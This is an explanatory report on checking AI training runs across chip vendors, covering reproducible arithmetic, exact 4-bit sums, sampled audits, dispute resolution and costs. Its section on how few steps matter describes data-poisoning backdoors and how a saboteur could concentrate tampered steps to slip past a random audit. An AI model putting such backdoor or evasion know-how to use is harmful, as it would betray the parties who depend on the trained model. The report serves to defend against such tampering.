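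The 8-bit integers made the run faster because RepOps could use matrix units for most of the matrix multiplications. Integer sums are exact as long as they fit in the 32 bits available, so the order in which a matrix unit adds the numbers doesn't change the result. Reproducible training in bfloat16 would have taken about 1.7 times as long.

But the short format probably made the model worse. By the end of training, OPEN-1B's loss was about 0.2 nats higher than that of a PyTorch version trained in bfloat16 with the same recipe, which means OPEN-1B typically gave the correct next token a probability about 18 per cent lower. The two runs differed in both number format and software, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reproducible arithmetic. A bfloat16 run with RepOps would be a fairer test.

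The format also made training less stable. In an early attempt, the scale that converts weights to 8-bit integers drifted until rounding errors swamped the weights. A common remedy is to round up or down at random, but this would have required a reproducible random-number generator inside the optimizer. Donaghy and colleagues instead recalculated the scale from the current weights at every step, which took about 2 per cent of the time.

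Fixing the order of addition does not necessarily slow training this much. Yang and colleagues cite an estimate that it reduces matrix-multiplication speed on NVIDIA chips by about 20 per cent. They also describe the end-to-end deterministic software that the Chinese company DeepSeek built to train its V4 model. DeepSeek replaced NVIDIA's matrix library with its own, which reportedly matched or beat a standard method in most major cases. Both examples use the matrix units' floating-point arithmetic, which RepOps has to avoid so that other makers' chips can repeat its results. Much of OPEN-1B's slowdown therefore probably comes from avoiding that arithmetic and from less mature code.

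A verifier who distrusts NVIDIA could run OPEN-1B's audit tool on an Apple chip or on an x86 or ARM processor, although slowly. Donaghy and colleagues describe the tool but don't report results from audits on these machines. RepOps is also proprietary, a serious obstacle for governments that want to inspect everything they run. This gives each government a further reason to write its own library to the same rules.

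### Imitating the matrix unit

The verifier could avoid slowing down the trainer by reproducing the trainer's arithmetic exactly. *Hawkeye*, by Srivastava, Boneh and others, does this for NVIDIA's tensor cores. The verifier needs to know which GPU did the work, but the trainer doesn't have to change its software or keep a log.

Like Khattak and colleagues, the researchers worked out the rounding rules from carefully chosen inputs. They wrote small programs that called the matrix instruction directly on blocks of 16 × 16 numbers. Each entry of the result is the sum of 16 products and a running total, and each test isolated one property of that sum:

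- **Grouping.** The researchers chose some of the 17 terms, gave them large values that cancelled to zero, and made the rest tiny. They then repeated the calculation with the large values replaced by zeros. If the results matched, the chip had added the chosen terms separately before it included the others. On the A100's generation, called Ampere, this happened only for the running total and the first eight products. The chip therefore adds those nine terms first and the other eight products afterwards.
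- **Precision.** They added 1, −1 and a small number, and reduced the small number until it vanished. Ampere chips preserved 2⁻²⁴ but lost 2⁻²⁵. The H100 keeps one more binary digit.
- **Rounding.** They replaced the small number with three quarters of 2⁻²⁴. Rounding to the nearest available number would give 2⁻²⁴, but the Ampere chip returned 0, so it simply drops the extra digits.
- **Overflow.** They added two bfloat16 products that were too large for FP32 but cancelled each other, plus a third that fitted. The chip returned the third product correctly. It can therefore hold a larger number temporarily, provided that the final result fits.

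The researchers turned these rules into a simulator that runs on an ordinary processor. They tested it against NVIDIA's Ampere, Hopper and Ada Lovelace chips, using FP16, bfloat16 and 8-bit floating point. It matched the hardware on all 100,000 random blocks, or about 25.6 million separate sums. Random tests may still miss cases as rare as the one that exposed the error in Khattak and colleagues' early MI300 model.

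The simulator is suitable for settling a dispute about a single operation, but it is too slow to repeat whole training steps. Multiplying two matrices of size 4,096 took between 41 and 53 seconds on an Apple M4 Pro, depending on the format and the chip it imitated, while an H100 needs well under a millisecond. At the simulator's speed, even one step of a run like OPEN-1B would take months. *Hawkeye* suggests a faster version that would use integer arithmetic on a GPU.

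Khattak and colleagues' software models of AMD's matrix cores could serve the same purpose when the trainer uses AMD chips. In both cases, the verifier needs an accurate model of only the trainer's matrix unit and can run it on any chip with reliable integer arithmetic. As with a tolerance, the parties should derive the model from several chips obtained separately, because the model would copy any permanent alteration that all the test chips shared.

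### Reconstructing the library

A model of the matrix unit doesn't cover how the surrounding software divides a long sum among many matrix instructions. To reproduce a multiplication by NVIDIA's cuBLAS library, the verifier also has to know which of the library's many routines ran and where that routine split the sum. *Hawkeye* leaves whole neural networks, including attention and convolution, to future work.

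Yang and colleagues worked out the missing rules for cuBLAS. They set three products in a row to 1,024, −1,024 and 2⁻¹⁵, and the rest to zero. The 2⁻¹⁵ is lost to rounding if the chip adds it to 1,024, but remains if the large numbers cancel first. In a sum of 576 products on NVIDIA's GB300, they kept 2⁻¹⁵ at position 0 and moved the adjacent large pair along the row. The result was zero until the pair started at position 192, when it became 2⁻¹⁵. After that, it was zero only when the pair started at position 383. The library had therefore split the sum into three parts of 192 products each, and the pair starting at 383 straddled the boundary between the second and third parts.

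There are too many possible matrix sizes to test each one this way, but cuBLAS chooses from a finite set of methods, so the researchers built tables that link its choices to orders of addition. They wrote their own matrix programs to follow these tables. On the GB300, they tested 110,813 random matrix sizes in FP16, with ten sets of inputs for each. Every result matched cuBLAS bit for bit except at 60 sizes, where a bug made cuBLAS leave out the products at the end of some very long sums.

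That bug shows a danger of copying a vendor's library too faithfully. If the verifier's copy also dropped the last products, the two sides would agree on a wrong result. The parties would do better to specify the order of addition themselves. The trainer would follow that order on its matrix units, and the verifier would imitate only those units.

For larger multiplications, the reconstructed programs ran at 56 to 93 per cent of cuBLAS's speed. When they also performed the next operation, they ran at 95 to 168 per cent of the speed of cuBLAS followed by a separate program for that operation. A trainer could therefore follow a known order and keep most of its speed, at least for matrix multiplication on NVIDIA hardware.

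These programs still run on NVIDIA's own matrix units. Yang and colleagues treat the sum inside one matrix instruction as exact until a single final rounding, which is enough when the trainer and verifier use the same circuits. A verifier with another vendor's chip would need the more detailed rules that *Hawkeye* measured, such as which digits the unit drops as it adds.

Yang and colleagues also wrote two tools, one for NVIDIA GPUs and one for AMD GPUs, that read compiled programs and determine whether two of them will give the same bits. They compared the tools' results with real output for 51,152 compiled versions on the GB300 and 4,500 on an AMD chip. Programs that a tool classed as equivalent always gave identical bits on the hardware, although the tools missed some equivalent programs. With these tools, each side could tune its software for speed without accidentally changing the agreed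 order.

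## Can exact sums make two vendors' chips agree bit for bit?

The order of addition changes a result only because chips round intermediate sums. Chips that keep every digit until a sum is complete, then round once by the same rule, all produce the same bits, whatever order they add in. The parties then don't have to prescribe an order, record rounding decisions or imitate another maker's circuits.

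### Short numbers make exact sums affordable

Whole numbers add up to the same total in any order, as long as there is room for all the digits. A floating-point number is a whole number times a power of two, so floating-point numbers can be added as whole numbers if they are all written in a small enough shared unit. But products of two bfloat16 numbers range in size from about 2⁻²⁶⁶ to 2²⁵⁴, as Khattak and colleagues note, so a running total that could hold any sum of them exactly would need more than 500 binary digits, compared with the 24 in FP32. Software can store the extra digits, but Rhyner and colleagues cite an exact matrix routine that was up to 16 times slower than an ordinary one.

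Exact sums need far fewer digits in shorter formats. OPEN-1B got exact sums from 8-bit integers, and CertiSum, a method by Rhyner and colleagues, gets them from the 4-bit format MXFP4. Each block of 32 numbers in MXFP4 shares a scale, which must be a power of two. The software chooses the scale based on the block's largest number, divides all 32 numbers by the scale, and rounds each result to the nearest value the format allows. With a scale of 1/8, for example, 0.4 becomes 3.2 and rounds to 3, which stands for 0.375. This rounding loses accuracy, but two chips that follow the same rule round identically, so only the later additions can make them disagree.

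In units of half the scale, the possible values are 0, ±1, ±2, ±3, ±4, ±6, ±8 and ±12, so the product of two of them is at most 144 in magnitude. FP32 can store every whole number up to 2²⁴, or 16,777,216. If all the blocks in a row have the same scale, a sum of up to 116,508 products will therefore always fit, since 116,508 × 144 = 16,777,152. A weight gradient adds one product for each token in the batch, so a batch of 16,384 tokens would be well within this limit.

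Unequal scales use up the margin because the unit has to suit the block with the smallest scale. Numbers in a block whose scale is 16 times as large can then reach 12 × 16 = 192 units. If the matching block in the other row also has a scale 16 times that row's smallest, a single product can reach 192 × 192 = 36,864.

| Scale relative to the smallest, in both rows | Largest product | Number of products that always fit |
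|---|---|---|
| 1 | 144 | 116,508 |
| 4 | 2,304 | 7,281 |
| 16 | 36,864 | 455 |
| 64 | 589,824 | 28 |

In the last row, even one block of 32 products may not fit. But these are worst cases, in which every number has the largest possible size. When Rhyner and colleagues trained a model on educational web pages, 24 digits were enough for 99.2 per cent of the matrix-multiplication results, whatever the order of addition.

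### Testing whether a sum was exact

CertiSum lets the chip add at full speed in its own way, and tests whether any rounding could have occurred. Let aₖ and bₖ be the entries of the two rows, expressed as whole numbers in their units. The sum is exact if

T = |a₁b₁| + |a₂b₂| + … + |aₙbₙ| < 2²⁴.

No subtotal can be larger than T, whatever the order of addition, so every subtotal fits. The test uses absolute values because the final sum can be small even when a subtotal is large. For example, (2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ equals 1, but FP32 returns 0 because it cannot store 2²⁴ + 1. The unit of the products must also be between 2⁻¹²⁶ and 2¹⁰³, so that no subtotal is too small or too large for FP32.

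Calculating T for every result would take as much work as the multiplication itself, so CertiSum first tries estimates that need less computation. While it converts a row to MXFP4, it records the sum of the absolute values (L), the largest absolute value (M) and the sum of the squares (Q). For rows a and b, the row bound is the smallest of L(a) × M(b), M(a) × L(b) and √(Q(a) × Q(b)). T can never exceed this bound, so if the bound is below 2²⁴, T is too.

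For the short rows a = (12, 1, 1, 1) and b = (1, 1, 1, 12), with blocks of two numbers instead of 32, the true value of T is 12 + 1 + 1 + 12 = 26.

| Bound | Method | Value in the example | Work required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row | Uses L, M and Q for whole rows | 147 | A few operations per result |
| Block | Applies the same formulas to each block and adds the answers | 34 | A matrix multiplication with sums 1/32 as long |
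| Tight | Adds the absolute products themselves | 26 | A second full MXFP4 multiplication |

The row bound is loose here because it doesn't account for the two 12s being in different places. CertiSum moves to the next bound only if the previous one fails.

The tight bound relies on the chip's own arithmetic, which may round. Rhyner and colleagues show that this rounding can't make the test pass a bad sum. If T is 2²⁴ or more, the running total must reach 2²⁴ at some point, and FP32 can store that number exactly. Adding more positive numbers can't lower the total, so the test will fail.

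### Recomputing and merging

A result that fails all three bounds may be wrong, so CertiSum recomputes it exactly in one of three ways. It can split the sum into pieces short enough to pass the test, add the products in 64-bit floating point after checking that they fit, or use integers that span several machine words. The last method always has enough room for sums of up to about 33 million products.

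CertiSum sends attention and nearly all weight gradients straight to the exact routines, because these calculations fail too often to be worth testing first. The exact routines did 46 to 68 per cent of the matrix arithmetic in the experiments. In the forward pass, the chip's native arithmetic produced 89 to 99 per cent of the results in the model's main layers, and fewer than 1 per cent of those needed recomputing.

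When a sum spans several chips, CertiSum's GPUs keep their subtotals as exact whole numbers and round only the combined total. Rounding each subtotal before sending it could lose the same digit as in the example above. The GPUs also form blocks according to each number's position in the whole matrix. Otherwise, a GPU whose share began in the middle of a block would use a different scale and round the numbers differently. Any division of the work must therefore fall on a multiple of 32.

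With exact sums, a verifier with one GPU could repeat a step that the trainer ran on several GPUs without having to combine the subtotals in the same order. OPEN-1B's verifier does have to reproduce that order.

### Attention and the rest of the step

Attention is harder to make exact because it involves exponentials and a division. For each token, the model scores the tokens it can attend to, turns the scores into weights with an exponential function, and takes a weighted average of those tokens' values. To keep the exponentials from growing too large, ordinary software subtracts the highest score found so far and rescales its subtotals whenever it finds a higher one. The rounding then depends on the order in which the software processes the tokens.

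CertiSum replaces this moving reference with a fixed one, taken from the first block of the text and the block that contains the current token. It rounds the weights and values to MXFP4, then computes the sum of the weighted values and the sum of the weights exactly. It divides the first sum by the second and rounds once.

The chips must also get the same weights from their exponentials. Each weight is rounded to one of eight non-negative MXFP4 values, so the exponentials can differ in the last digit as long as they round to the same value. The NVIDIA version finds that value by comparing each input with a list of thresholds. The AMD version uses the chip's own exponential instruction, after a check that it gives the same rounded value as the thresholds for every input that can occur.

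Both versions share their definitions for the rest of the step, where the loss calculation relies on the host computer's CPU for logarithms and some difficult exponentials. A trainer and verifier who distrust each other should therefore examine the host's CPU and math library as well as the accelerator.

### Two hundred identical steps

Rhyner and colleagues used CertiSum to repeat the 200 steps of Qwen3-8B-Base training in which ordinary vendor software had given different losses on the MI350X and the GB200 from the start. This time the losses were identical at every step, with one GPU and with four from each maker, and on both web pages and program code. The fingerprints they took at each step also matched, as did the hashes of the final weights and optimizer values.

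The four-GPU runs did not test exact merging across vendors, because they did not split any sum between GPUs. The AMD-only runs changed the arrangement of GPUs every 40 steps, and some arrangements required merging because they split the batch or the text. With CertiSum, their losses matched those of an uninterrupted one-GPU run at all 200 steps.

A related model also answered 32 questions on AMD chips, first one at a time on one GPU and then in batches of four on four GPUs. All 32 answers were the same in both setups with CertiSum, while seven differed with deterministic bfloat16 software. Such differences matter in reinforcement learning, where a model trains on text it generated, because one changed word alters the data for later steps.

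These results are promising, but they come from a preprint with small experiments. Each cross-vendor run processed about 0.8 million tokens, compared with 400 billion for OPEN-1B, and no test used more than four GPUs. Two hundred steps are also too few to show how 4-bit arithmetic, especially in attention, affects a finished model. Training in this format is possible on a much larger scale. *Practical FP4 Training for Large-Scale MoE Models on Hopper GPUs* (2026) describes an MXFP4 system for a model with 671 billion weights on 256 NVIDIA GPUs, but its experiments measured speed and memory use, not reproducibility.

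### The cost of exactness

Rhyner and colleagues timed three models with 8 to 14 billion weights on one to four MI350X GPUs. The larger inputs had 16,384 tokens per step and the smaller ones 4,096 or 8,192. (When each GPU had its own share of the batch, these figures were per GPU.)

| CertiSum compared with | Time per step, larger inputs | Time per step, smaller inputs |
|---|---|---|
| The same design with ordinary MXFP4 sums | 11.8 to 60.5% longer | 15.4 to 77.3% longer |
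| The faster of two bfloat16 versions | 0 to 19% shorter | 26% shorter to 36% longer |
| The faster of two deterministic bfloat16 versions | 11 to 41% shorter | 30% shorter to 34% longer |

The first row shows how much exactness slows training for someone who would use MXFP4 anyway. A trainer who would otherwise use bfloat16 might lose no time, though the shorter format could reduce quality somewhat. Either way, the slowdown is much smaller than OPEN-1B's, which was at least fivefold. It also depends on the data. Switching from web pages to program code lengthened CertiSum's steps by 16 to 22 per cent and hardly affected the other versions. Rhyner and colleagues published no timings for the GB200, so the slowdown on NVIDIA hardware is unknown.

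### Exact sums in other formats

CertiSum currently works only with MXFP4. Its designers expect the approach to extend to a 6-bit relative of MXFP4 and to NVIDIA's NVFP4, though each would need new bounds and routines. It would also work with 8-bit numbers with shared scales, but these have more digits, so more sums would fail the test and need the slow routines.

Eight-bit integers remain an alternative, and *EmuGEMM* (2026) uses them to imitate more precise arithmetic. A 32-bit total can hold about 131,000 products without overflowing, even if each has the largest possible size, 16,384. But NVIDIA has cut the speed of 8-bit integer arithmetic on its B300, and 4-bit floating point is now among the fastest formats on AI chips.

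Some researchers therefore build integers out of 4-bit floating-point numbers. The 4-bit format can't represent 5, for example, but it can represent 1 and −8, and 5 = 13 × 1 − 8. *DGEMM with Ozaki Scheme I/II on FP4 Tensor Cores* (2026) used this method to reproduce 8-bit integer multiplication exactly on an NVIDIA Blackwell card, and *AWE* (2026) reduced the number of 4-bit multiplications needed. Both techniques were designed for scientific computing. They use an encoding chosen in advance to be safe for the largest possible inputs, whereas CertiSum checks the numbers that actually occur. They could still help parties who want exact sums in a longer format and can accept several multiplications in place of one.

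### Does the chip keep enough digits?

The proofs behind CertiSum assume that the matrix unit returns the exact answer whenever FP32 can store it. A unit that adds many products at once aligns them with the largest and may drop the lowest bits. It satisfies the assumption only if it keeps at least 24 bits during alignment. The MXFP4 standard doesn't require this, and Rhyner and colleagues advise testing for it with each routine on each chip.

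There is good reason to test. *FP64 Is All You Want, INT8 Is All You Need* (Mazumder, Calotoiu and Hoefler, 2026) depends on the same property and reports that NVIDIA's programming manual doesn't specify the precision of these additions on the B200 and B300. In 8-bit floating point, NVIDIA's earlier Hopper and Ada chips keep only about 13 binary places, so 16,384 + 1 comes to 16,384, although FP32 can store 16,385. On Ada this contradicts the manual, which specifies at least FP32 precision.

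The evidence for newer chips is better but incomplete. *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture* (2025) reports that the B200 returns totals of 4-bit products in FP32, but the output format doesn't show how many digits the circuit keeps while adding. Mazumder and colleagues checked B200 totals up to 2²⁴ bit for bit against an exact calculation on an ordinary processor, but they used 8-bit inputs. Khattak and Mikaitis's software models cover the B200 but not 4-bit formats, and Khattak and colleagues had no access to the MI350X generation.

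CertiSum's own test can't settle the question, because the test runs on the chip under suspicion. A matrix unit that silently dropped digits, or that someone had tampered with, could give a wrong sum and still pass.

A second vendor's result is a useful check because an exact sum has only one correct value, so two chips that both add exactly must agree. If one drops digits, its result will usually differ from the other's, and even if both do, they will rarely make the same error, because they group and round their products differently. The 200-step match is therefore good evidence that both chips met the assumption for the sums that arose in those runs. It is weaker evidence for rare cases, such as totals very close to 2²⁴, which the parties should test separately.

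Exact sums also make disagreements easier to resolve. Any ordinary processor can recompute the disputed sum with whole numbers and show which chip is wrong. Unlike using *Hawkeye*'s simulator, this check doesn't require knowing how either chip rounds. It would also expose an error that both chips shared.

### Ascend chips and TPUs

The Atlas 350, a card with one of Huawei's Ascend 950 chips, went on sale in March 2026 with the MXFP4 support Huawei had announced, according to Lockwood's *Ascend 910*. Its rated speed in MXFP4 is nearly four times its speed in bfloat16. Huawei also lists the format for its large Atlas 950 systems. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined* indicates that the older Ascend 910C lacks it. It is unclear whether any of Google's TPUs handle MXFP4 natively.

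Support for the format doesn't guarantee exact sums. *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Pre-training on Ascend NPUs* (2026), which compares MXFP4 with Huawei's own 4-bit format, describes circuits that combine 64 pairs of 4-bit numbers in one operation. The parties would have to measure how many digits these circuits keep. They might also need CertiSum's integer routines for recomputing sums, because Wen and colleagues had trouble with 64-bit numbers on the Ascend 910B.

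A chip without native MXFP4 support could still take part, but more slowly. Except at extreme scales, bfloat16 can store every MXFP4 value exactly, so the chip could convert the numbers and multiply them in its bfloat16 matrix unit. If that unit keeps enough digits, or the software splits the sums into short pieces, the result will match a native MXFP4 chip's.

None of the experiments in the table below included an Ascend chip or a TPU, so neither has yet been shown to agree bit for bit with another maker's accelerator. Most of the work has used chips from a single maker. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), for example, fixed the order of ordinary FP32 operations and got identical results from three generations of NVIDIA GPUs, but it describes agreement across vendors as an open problem. CertiSum's experiment is the only one in which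 accelerators from two makers completed the same training steps with identical results.

| Method | Work | Hardware | What agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact sums in MXFP4 | Rhyner and colleagues | AMD MI350X and NVIDIA GB200 | Training states of an 8-billion-weight model over 200 steps |
| Recorded rounding decisions | Srivastava and colleagues | NVIDIA A40, Titan XP and RTX 2080 Ti | Weights of two small models after training |
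| Fixed order of FP32 operations | *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* | NVIDIA Ampere, Ada and Hopper GPUs | Outputs of the linear layers in finished models |
| Software imitation of the matrix unit | *Hawkeye* | NVIDIA Ampere, Ada and Hopper GPUs, each with an ordinary processor | 100,000 random blocks |
| Software imitation of the matrix unit | Khattak and colleagues | AMD MI100, MI250 and MI300X, each with a software model | 10 million sets of random inputs |
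| Fixed order of every operation (RepOps) | Donaghy and colleagues | NVIDIA GPUs, Apple chips, and x86 and ARM processors | Audit tool supports all of them, but no cross-vendor audit results published |

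## How many steps must be re-run, and what does it cost?

Once two vendors' chips agree bit for bit, re-running a step shows clearly whether its result can be reproduced, but the parties still have to decide how many steps to re-run. A small random sample will expose tampering that affects much of the run. It will probably miss a saboteur who alters only a few steps, which may be enough to plant a back door.

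### The chance of catching tampering

Suppose the verifier re-runs a share p of the steps, chosen at random after the trainer has committed to its hashes. Any one altered step escapes the sample with probability 1 − p. If the saboteur altered k steps, all of them escape with probability of about (1 − p)ᵏ, so

chance of catching the tampering ≈ 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

This assumes an exact comparison. With a tolerance, p has to be multiplied by the chance that a single check notices the change.

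OPEN-1B's run had 80,957 steps. If a saboteur had altered 10 of them, re-running a random 1 per cent of the steps would have had about a 10 per cent chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰) of catching the tampering. For a 95 per cent chance, the verifier would have had to re-run 26 per cent of the steps. The table gives these figures for other numbers of altered steps in a run of the same length.

| Altered steps | Caught by a 1% audit | Caught by a 5% audit | Steps to re-run for a 95% chance |
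|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 76,909 (95%) |
| 10 | 10% | 40% | 20,957 (26%) |
| 100 | 63% | 99.4% | 2,389 (3%) |
| 250 | 92% | Over 99.99% | 964 (1.2%) |
| 810 (1% of the run) | 99.97% | Over 99.99% | 299 (0.4%) |

Widespread tampering therefore takes few checks to find. If n random checks all pass, the verifier can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 3/n of the steps were altered. The 3 comes from solving (1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05 for the altered share f, which gives about 3/n when n is large. After 300 clean checks, the limit is 1 per cent however long the run was, but 1 per cent of OPEN-1B's run is still about 810 steps.

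A 40 per cent chance of exposure might deter a government that would lose its place in the project if caught. It is much less reassuring to the other parties if they plan to rely on the finished model.

Several verifiers together can cover more of the run. If three each independently draw 5 per cent of the steps at random, they will re-run about 14 per cent in total. Donaghy and colleagues hope that volunteers will eventually cover all of OPEN-1B's steps, each certifying a few. In a joint project, however, a government may count only the steps that it or a party with opposing interests re-ran.

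### Sampling single steps

OPEN-1B's developers released a checkpoint only every 100 steps. To check step 5,050, an outsider has to repeat everything from step 5,001, so it makes sense to check whole blocks of 100 steps. A saboteur who knows this can put all 10 altered steps in one block. An audit of 1 per cent of the blocks then has only a 1 per cent chance of catching them.

The trainer can let the verifier re-run single steps by briefly keeping its most recent training states. After the trainer publishes the hash for a step, the verifier randomly decides whether to request the state from which that step started or let the trainer delete it. The trainer has to copy its state off the accelerators at every step, but OPEN-1B's software already did this to compute the hashes.

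### How few steps could matter?

The best evidence on how little tampering is needed comes from research on poisoned training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 language models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 malicious documents through the training data. Each document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish, and they aimed to produce a model that wrote normally until the trigger appeared.

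The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on models of every size, although the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-weight model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text.

In a run as long as OPEN-1B's, 250 randomly scattered documents would nearly all land in different steps. A chip that imitated their effect would therefore have to alter about 250 steps, and an audit of 1 per cent of the steps would have a 92 per cent chance of catching it.

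A saboteur would want to use fewer steps. Souly and colleagues looked at this indirectly in a second experiment, where a trigger made a 6.9-billion-weight model switch from English to German. When they put more poisoned examples in each batch, the model needed more of them in total to learn the behaviour. They suggest that a model may need a certain number of successive steps on poisoned data, but they didn't establish a minimum.

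Part of this evidence also applies to altered computation. A tampered chip could add a poisoned document's gradient to the real one, and the weights would change just as if the document had been in the batch. So if 250 poisoned documents can plant a particular back door, 250 altered steps can too.

The converse doesn't hold, because a chip can write any numbers into the weights, including changes that training on documents couldn't produce. In principle, a saboteur could secretly train a copy of the model with a back door and substitute its weights in a single step. The change would probably be much larger than an ordinary update, so the verifier should also compare the sizes of updates between the checkpoints it receives. A more careful saboteur could spread the change over a few dozen steps. Nobody has measured how few steps would be enough, so the parties can't derive a safe sampling rate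 from the poisoning experiments.

An implant in a chip is also harder to build than a poisoned document. It has to recognise the training program, find the right weights in memory and carry or receive the malicious change. Poisoning the data requires none of this, and a cross-vendor check would not detect it.

A saboteur has a reason to tamper late in training, because the language-switching back door slowly weakened when Souly and colleagues continued training on clean data for at least 1,700 steps. The verifier could therefore re-run every step near the end of training and sample the earlier ones, but it shouldn't rely on early tampering wearing off. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) planted back doors in models with 1.7 and 4 billion weights, and the more effective of its two designs survived all the later clean training that turned the models into agents. The study's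 poisoning rate was 0.1 per cent, about 600 times the lowest successful rate in the earlier study.

These findings support sampling as a deterrent and as a defence against persistent tampering, but a party that must rule out even a single altered step needs a full duplicate of the run.

### Narrowing a dispute to one operation

If a full duplicate run gives different results from the original, somebody has to decide which results are right. *Verde*, the dispute procedure by Arun and colleagues, lets a referee do this with very little computing. It adapts a method that Canetti, Riva and Rothblum devised for ordinary programs. If two parties start from the same state and end with different ones, there must be a first operation on which they disagreed.

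Verde finds that operation in two phases. In the first, the parties locate the step:

1. Each party sends the referee the hashes of, say, 20 checkpoints spread evenly over the run.
2. The referee finds the last checkpoint on which they agree and the next one, on which they don't.
3. Both parties repeat the part of the run between those two points, save 20 new checkpoints within it, and send the new hashes.
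4. They continue until a single step remains.

For a run of 80,957 steps, the first round narrows the search to about 4,050 steps, the second to about 200, the third to 10 and the fourth to one. Each party repeats a little over 5 per cent of the run. With 100 checkpoints per round, each would repeat only about 1 per cent but store five times as much. Arun and colleagues estimate that this would raise storage for a model with 8 billion weights from a few hundred gigabytes to a few terabytes.

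In the second phase, the parties compare records of every operation in the disputed step, including those that compute gradients and update the weights. Each record names the operation and gives the hashes of its inputs and outputs. The parties' hashes for the step are themselves computed from these records, so neither can invent a different set afterwards. The referee looks at the first record that differs:

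- If the parties list different operations or connections, the referee consults the agreed description of the model.
- If they list different inputs, the referee traces the input back to the starting checkpoint or to an earlier operation, on which they still agreed.
- If only the outputs differ, the referee recomputes the operation.

Arun and colleagues estimate that the referee's calculation takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. The referee can therefore use a slow processor that all sides accept, or each delegation can do the calculation on its own. The referee does have to see the inputs to the disputed operation, which may include some of the model's weights.

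The guarantee requires at least one honest party, whose result the referee will always accept, even if every other party is lying. If all the parties are dishonest but disagree, the referee exposes all but one and accepts that one's wrong result. If they all report the same wrong result, whether by agreement or because the same fault affected them all, no dispute arises.

A sampled audit can use the second phase alone, since the parties already know which step is in dispute.

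### What a check costs

Let C be the number of chip-hours that an ordinary training run would take on the trainer's accelerators. The extra cost of cross-vendor checking is then roughly

(r − 1)C + prC/s + D + E.

Here r is the factor by which reproducible arithmetic lengthens training, p is the share of steps that are re-run, and s is the speed of the verifier's chip relative to the trainer's. D is the cost of storing and moving checkpoints, and E is the cost of adapting the software. The first two terms are in chip-hours, and each needs its own price per chip-hour if one vendor's chips cost more to run than the other's.

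The value of s depends on which chips the parties pair. AMD's MI350X, Google's Ironwood TPU and NVIDIA's B200 are all rated at a peak of about 2.3 quadrillion bfloat16 operations per second, so by that measure s is about 1 for this generation. Huawei's chips are slower. *China's AI Chip Deficit* (McGuire, December 2025) cites an estimate by DeepSeek researchers that the Ascend 910C performs 60 per cent as well as an NVIDIA H100. Press reports tied that figure to running finished models, so the figure for training may differ. McGuire put the best American chips at about five times the rated processing power of Huawei's best, and expected the gap to reach seventeen times by the second half of 2027.

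The next table gives the first two terms as multiples of the ordinary run. An r of 1.3 is in line with CertiSum's small tests, and an r of 5.2 is the slowdown of OPEN-1B's software on 48 GPUs without hashing.

| Speed of the verifier's chip (s) | 5% audit, r = 1.3 | Full duplicate, r = 1.3 | 5% audit, r = 5.2 | Full duplicate, r = 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (AMD or TPU with NVIDIA) | 0.37 | 1.6 | 4.5 | 9.4 |
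| 0.6 (Ascend 910C with H100) | 0.41 | 2.5 | 4.6 | 12.9 |
| 0.2 (Ascend 910C with the best American chips of 2025) | 0.63 | 6.8 | 5.5 | 30.2 |

With slow reproducible software, most of the overhead of a 5 per cent audit comes from the trainer's own delay, which affects every step, including the 95 per cent that nobody re-runs. Reducing r therefore saves much more than reducing the sample. If the verifier instead imitates the trainer's arithmetic, r falls to 1 for the trainer, but the second term must be multiplied by the imitation's slowdown, which is currently very large.

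These are rough estimates, because nobody has published speeds for reproducible training on an Ascend chip or a TPU. The number format could change how the chips rank. For example, McGuire notes that on Huawei's roadmap, the Ascend 950 has less rated processing power than the 910C, but the 950 supports MXFP4 natively, so it could be faster with CertiSum.

To keep up with the run, the verifier needs p/s chips for each of the trainer's. A trainer with 100,000 H100s would need a verifier with about 8,300 Ascend 910Cs for a 5 per cent audit, or about 167,000 for a full duplicate. McGuire cites estimates of 200,000 to 400,000 chips for Huawei's entire output in 2025. The verifier could use fewer chips and fall behind, but the trainer would then lose more work whenever a failed check sent the run back to an earlier checkpoint.

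Re-running a small model's training takes little hardware. A single H100 could repeat 5 per cent of OPEN-1B's run in about six weeks, and all of it in about two and a half years, at the speed per GPU that Donaghy and colleagues measured on one server.

### Storing and moving checkpoints

OPEN-1B's training state uses 2 bytes for each weight and 4 bytes for each of the optimizer's two running averages of that weight's gradients. At 10 bytes per weight, the state for 1.61 billion weights takes up about 16 gigabytes. Saving it at every step would have required 1.3 petabytes, while saving only the starting states for a 5 per cent sample of steps would require 65 terabytes.

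A model with a trillion weights in the same formats would need 10 terabytes per state, and a 5 per cent sample of a run of the same length would come to about 40 petabytes. The verifier can delete each state after a successful check, so it doesn't need to store them all at once. Moving the states is harder, because a connection of 100 gigabits per second would take about 13 minutes to transfer each one. If steps took 28 seconds, as most of OPEN-1B's did, the verifier would need a new state about every 9 minutes for a 5 per cent audit, faster than the connection could deliver them. Placing the verifier's machines in the trainer's data centre, on a faster network, would avoid the problem.

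### Adapting the software

Developers have trained large models on Ascend chips. Huawei reported in 2025 that it had used 8,192 of them to train Pangu Ultra, a language model with 135 billion weights. In January 2026 the Chinese company Zhipu released an image model, GLM-Image, and said it had trained the model entirely on Ascend hardware.

Moving an established training program to Ascend can still fail. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had failed to complete a successful training run for its next model on Ascend chips, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and had returned to NVIDIA chips for training. Ant Group, which moved training of its Ling models between different types of accelerator, reported in 2025 that it had to align basic operations across the platforms to limit drift.

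Unlike these projects, a cross-vendor check needs bit-identical results, and the reproducible routines used to get them can introduce errors of their own. In an early attempt at OPEN-1B, the gradients began to grow slowly after about 116 billion tokens. Donaghy and colleagues traced this to their 8-bit attention routine, which returned zero for one part of the gradient. An exact re-run with the same library would have repeated the error, so comparing the two runs would not have revealed it.

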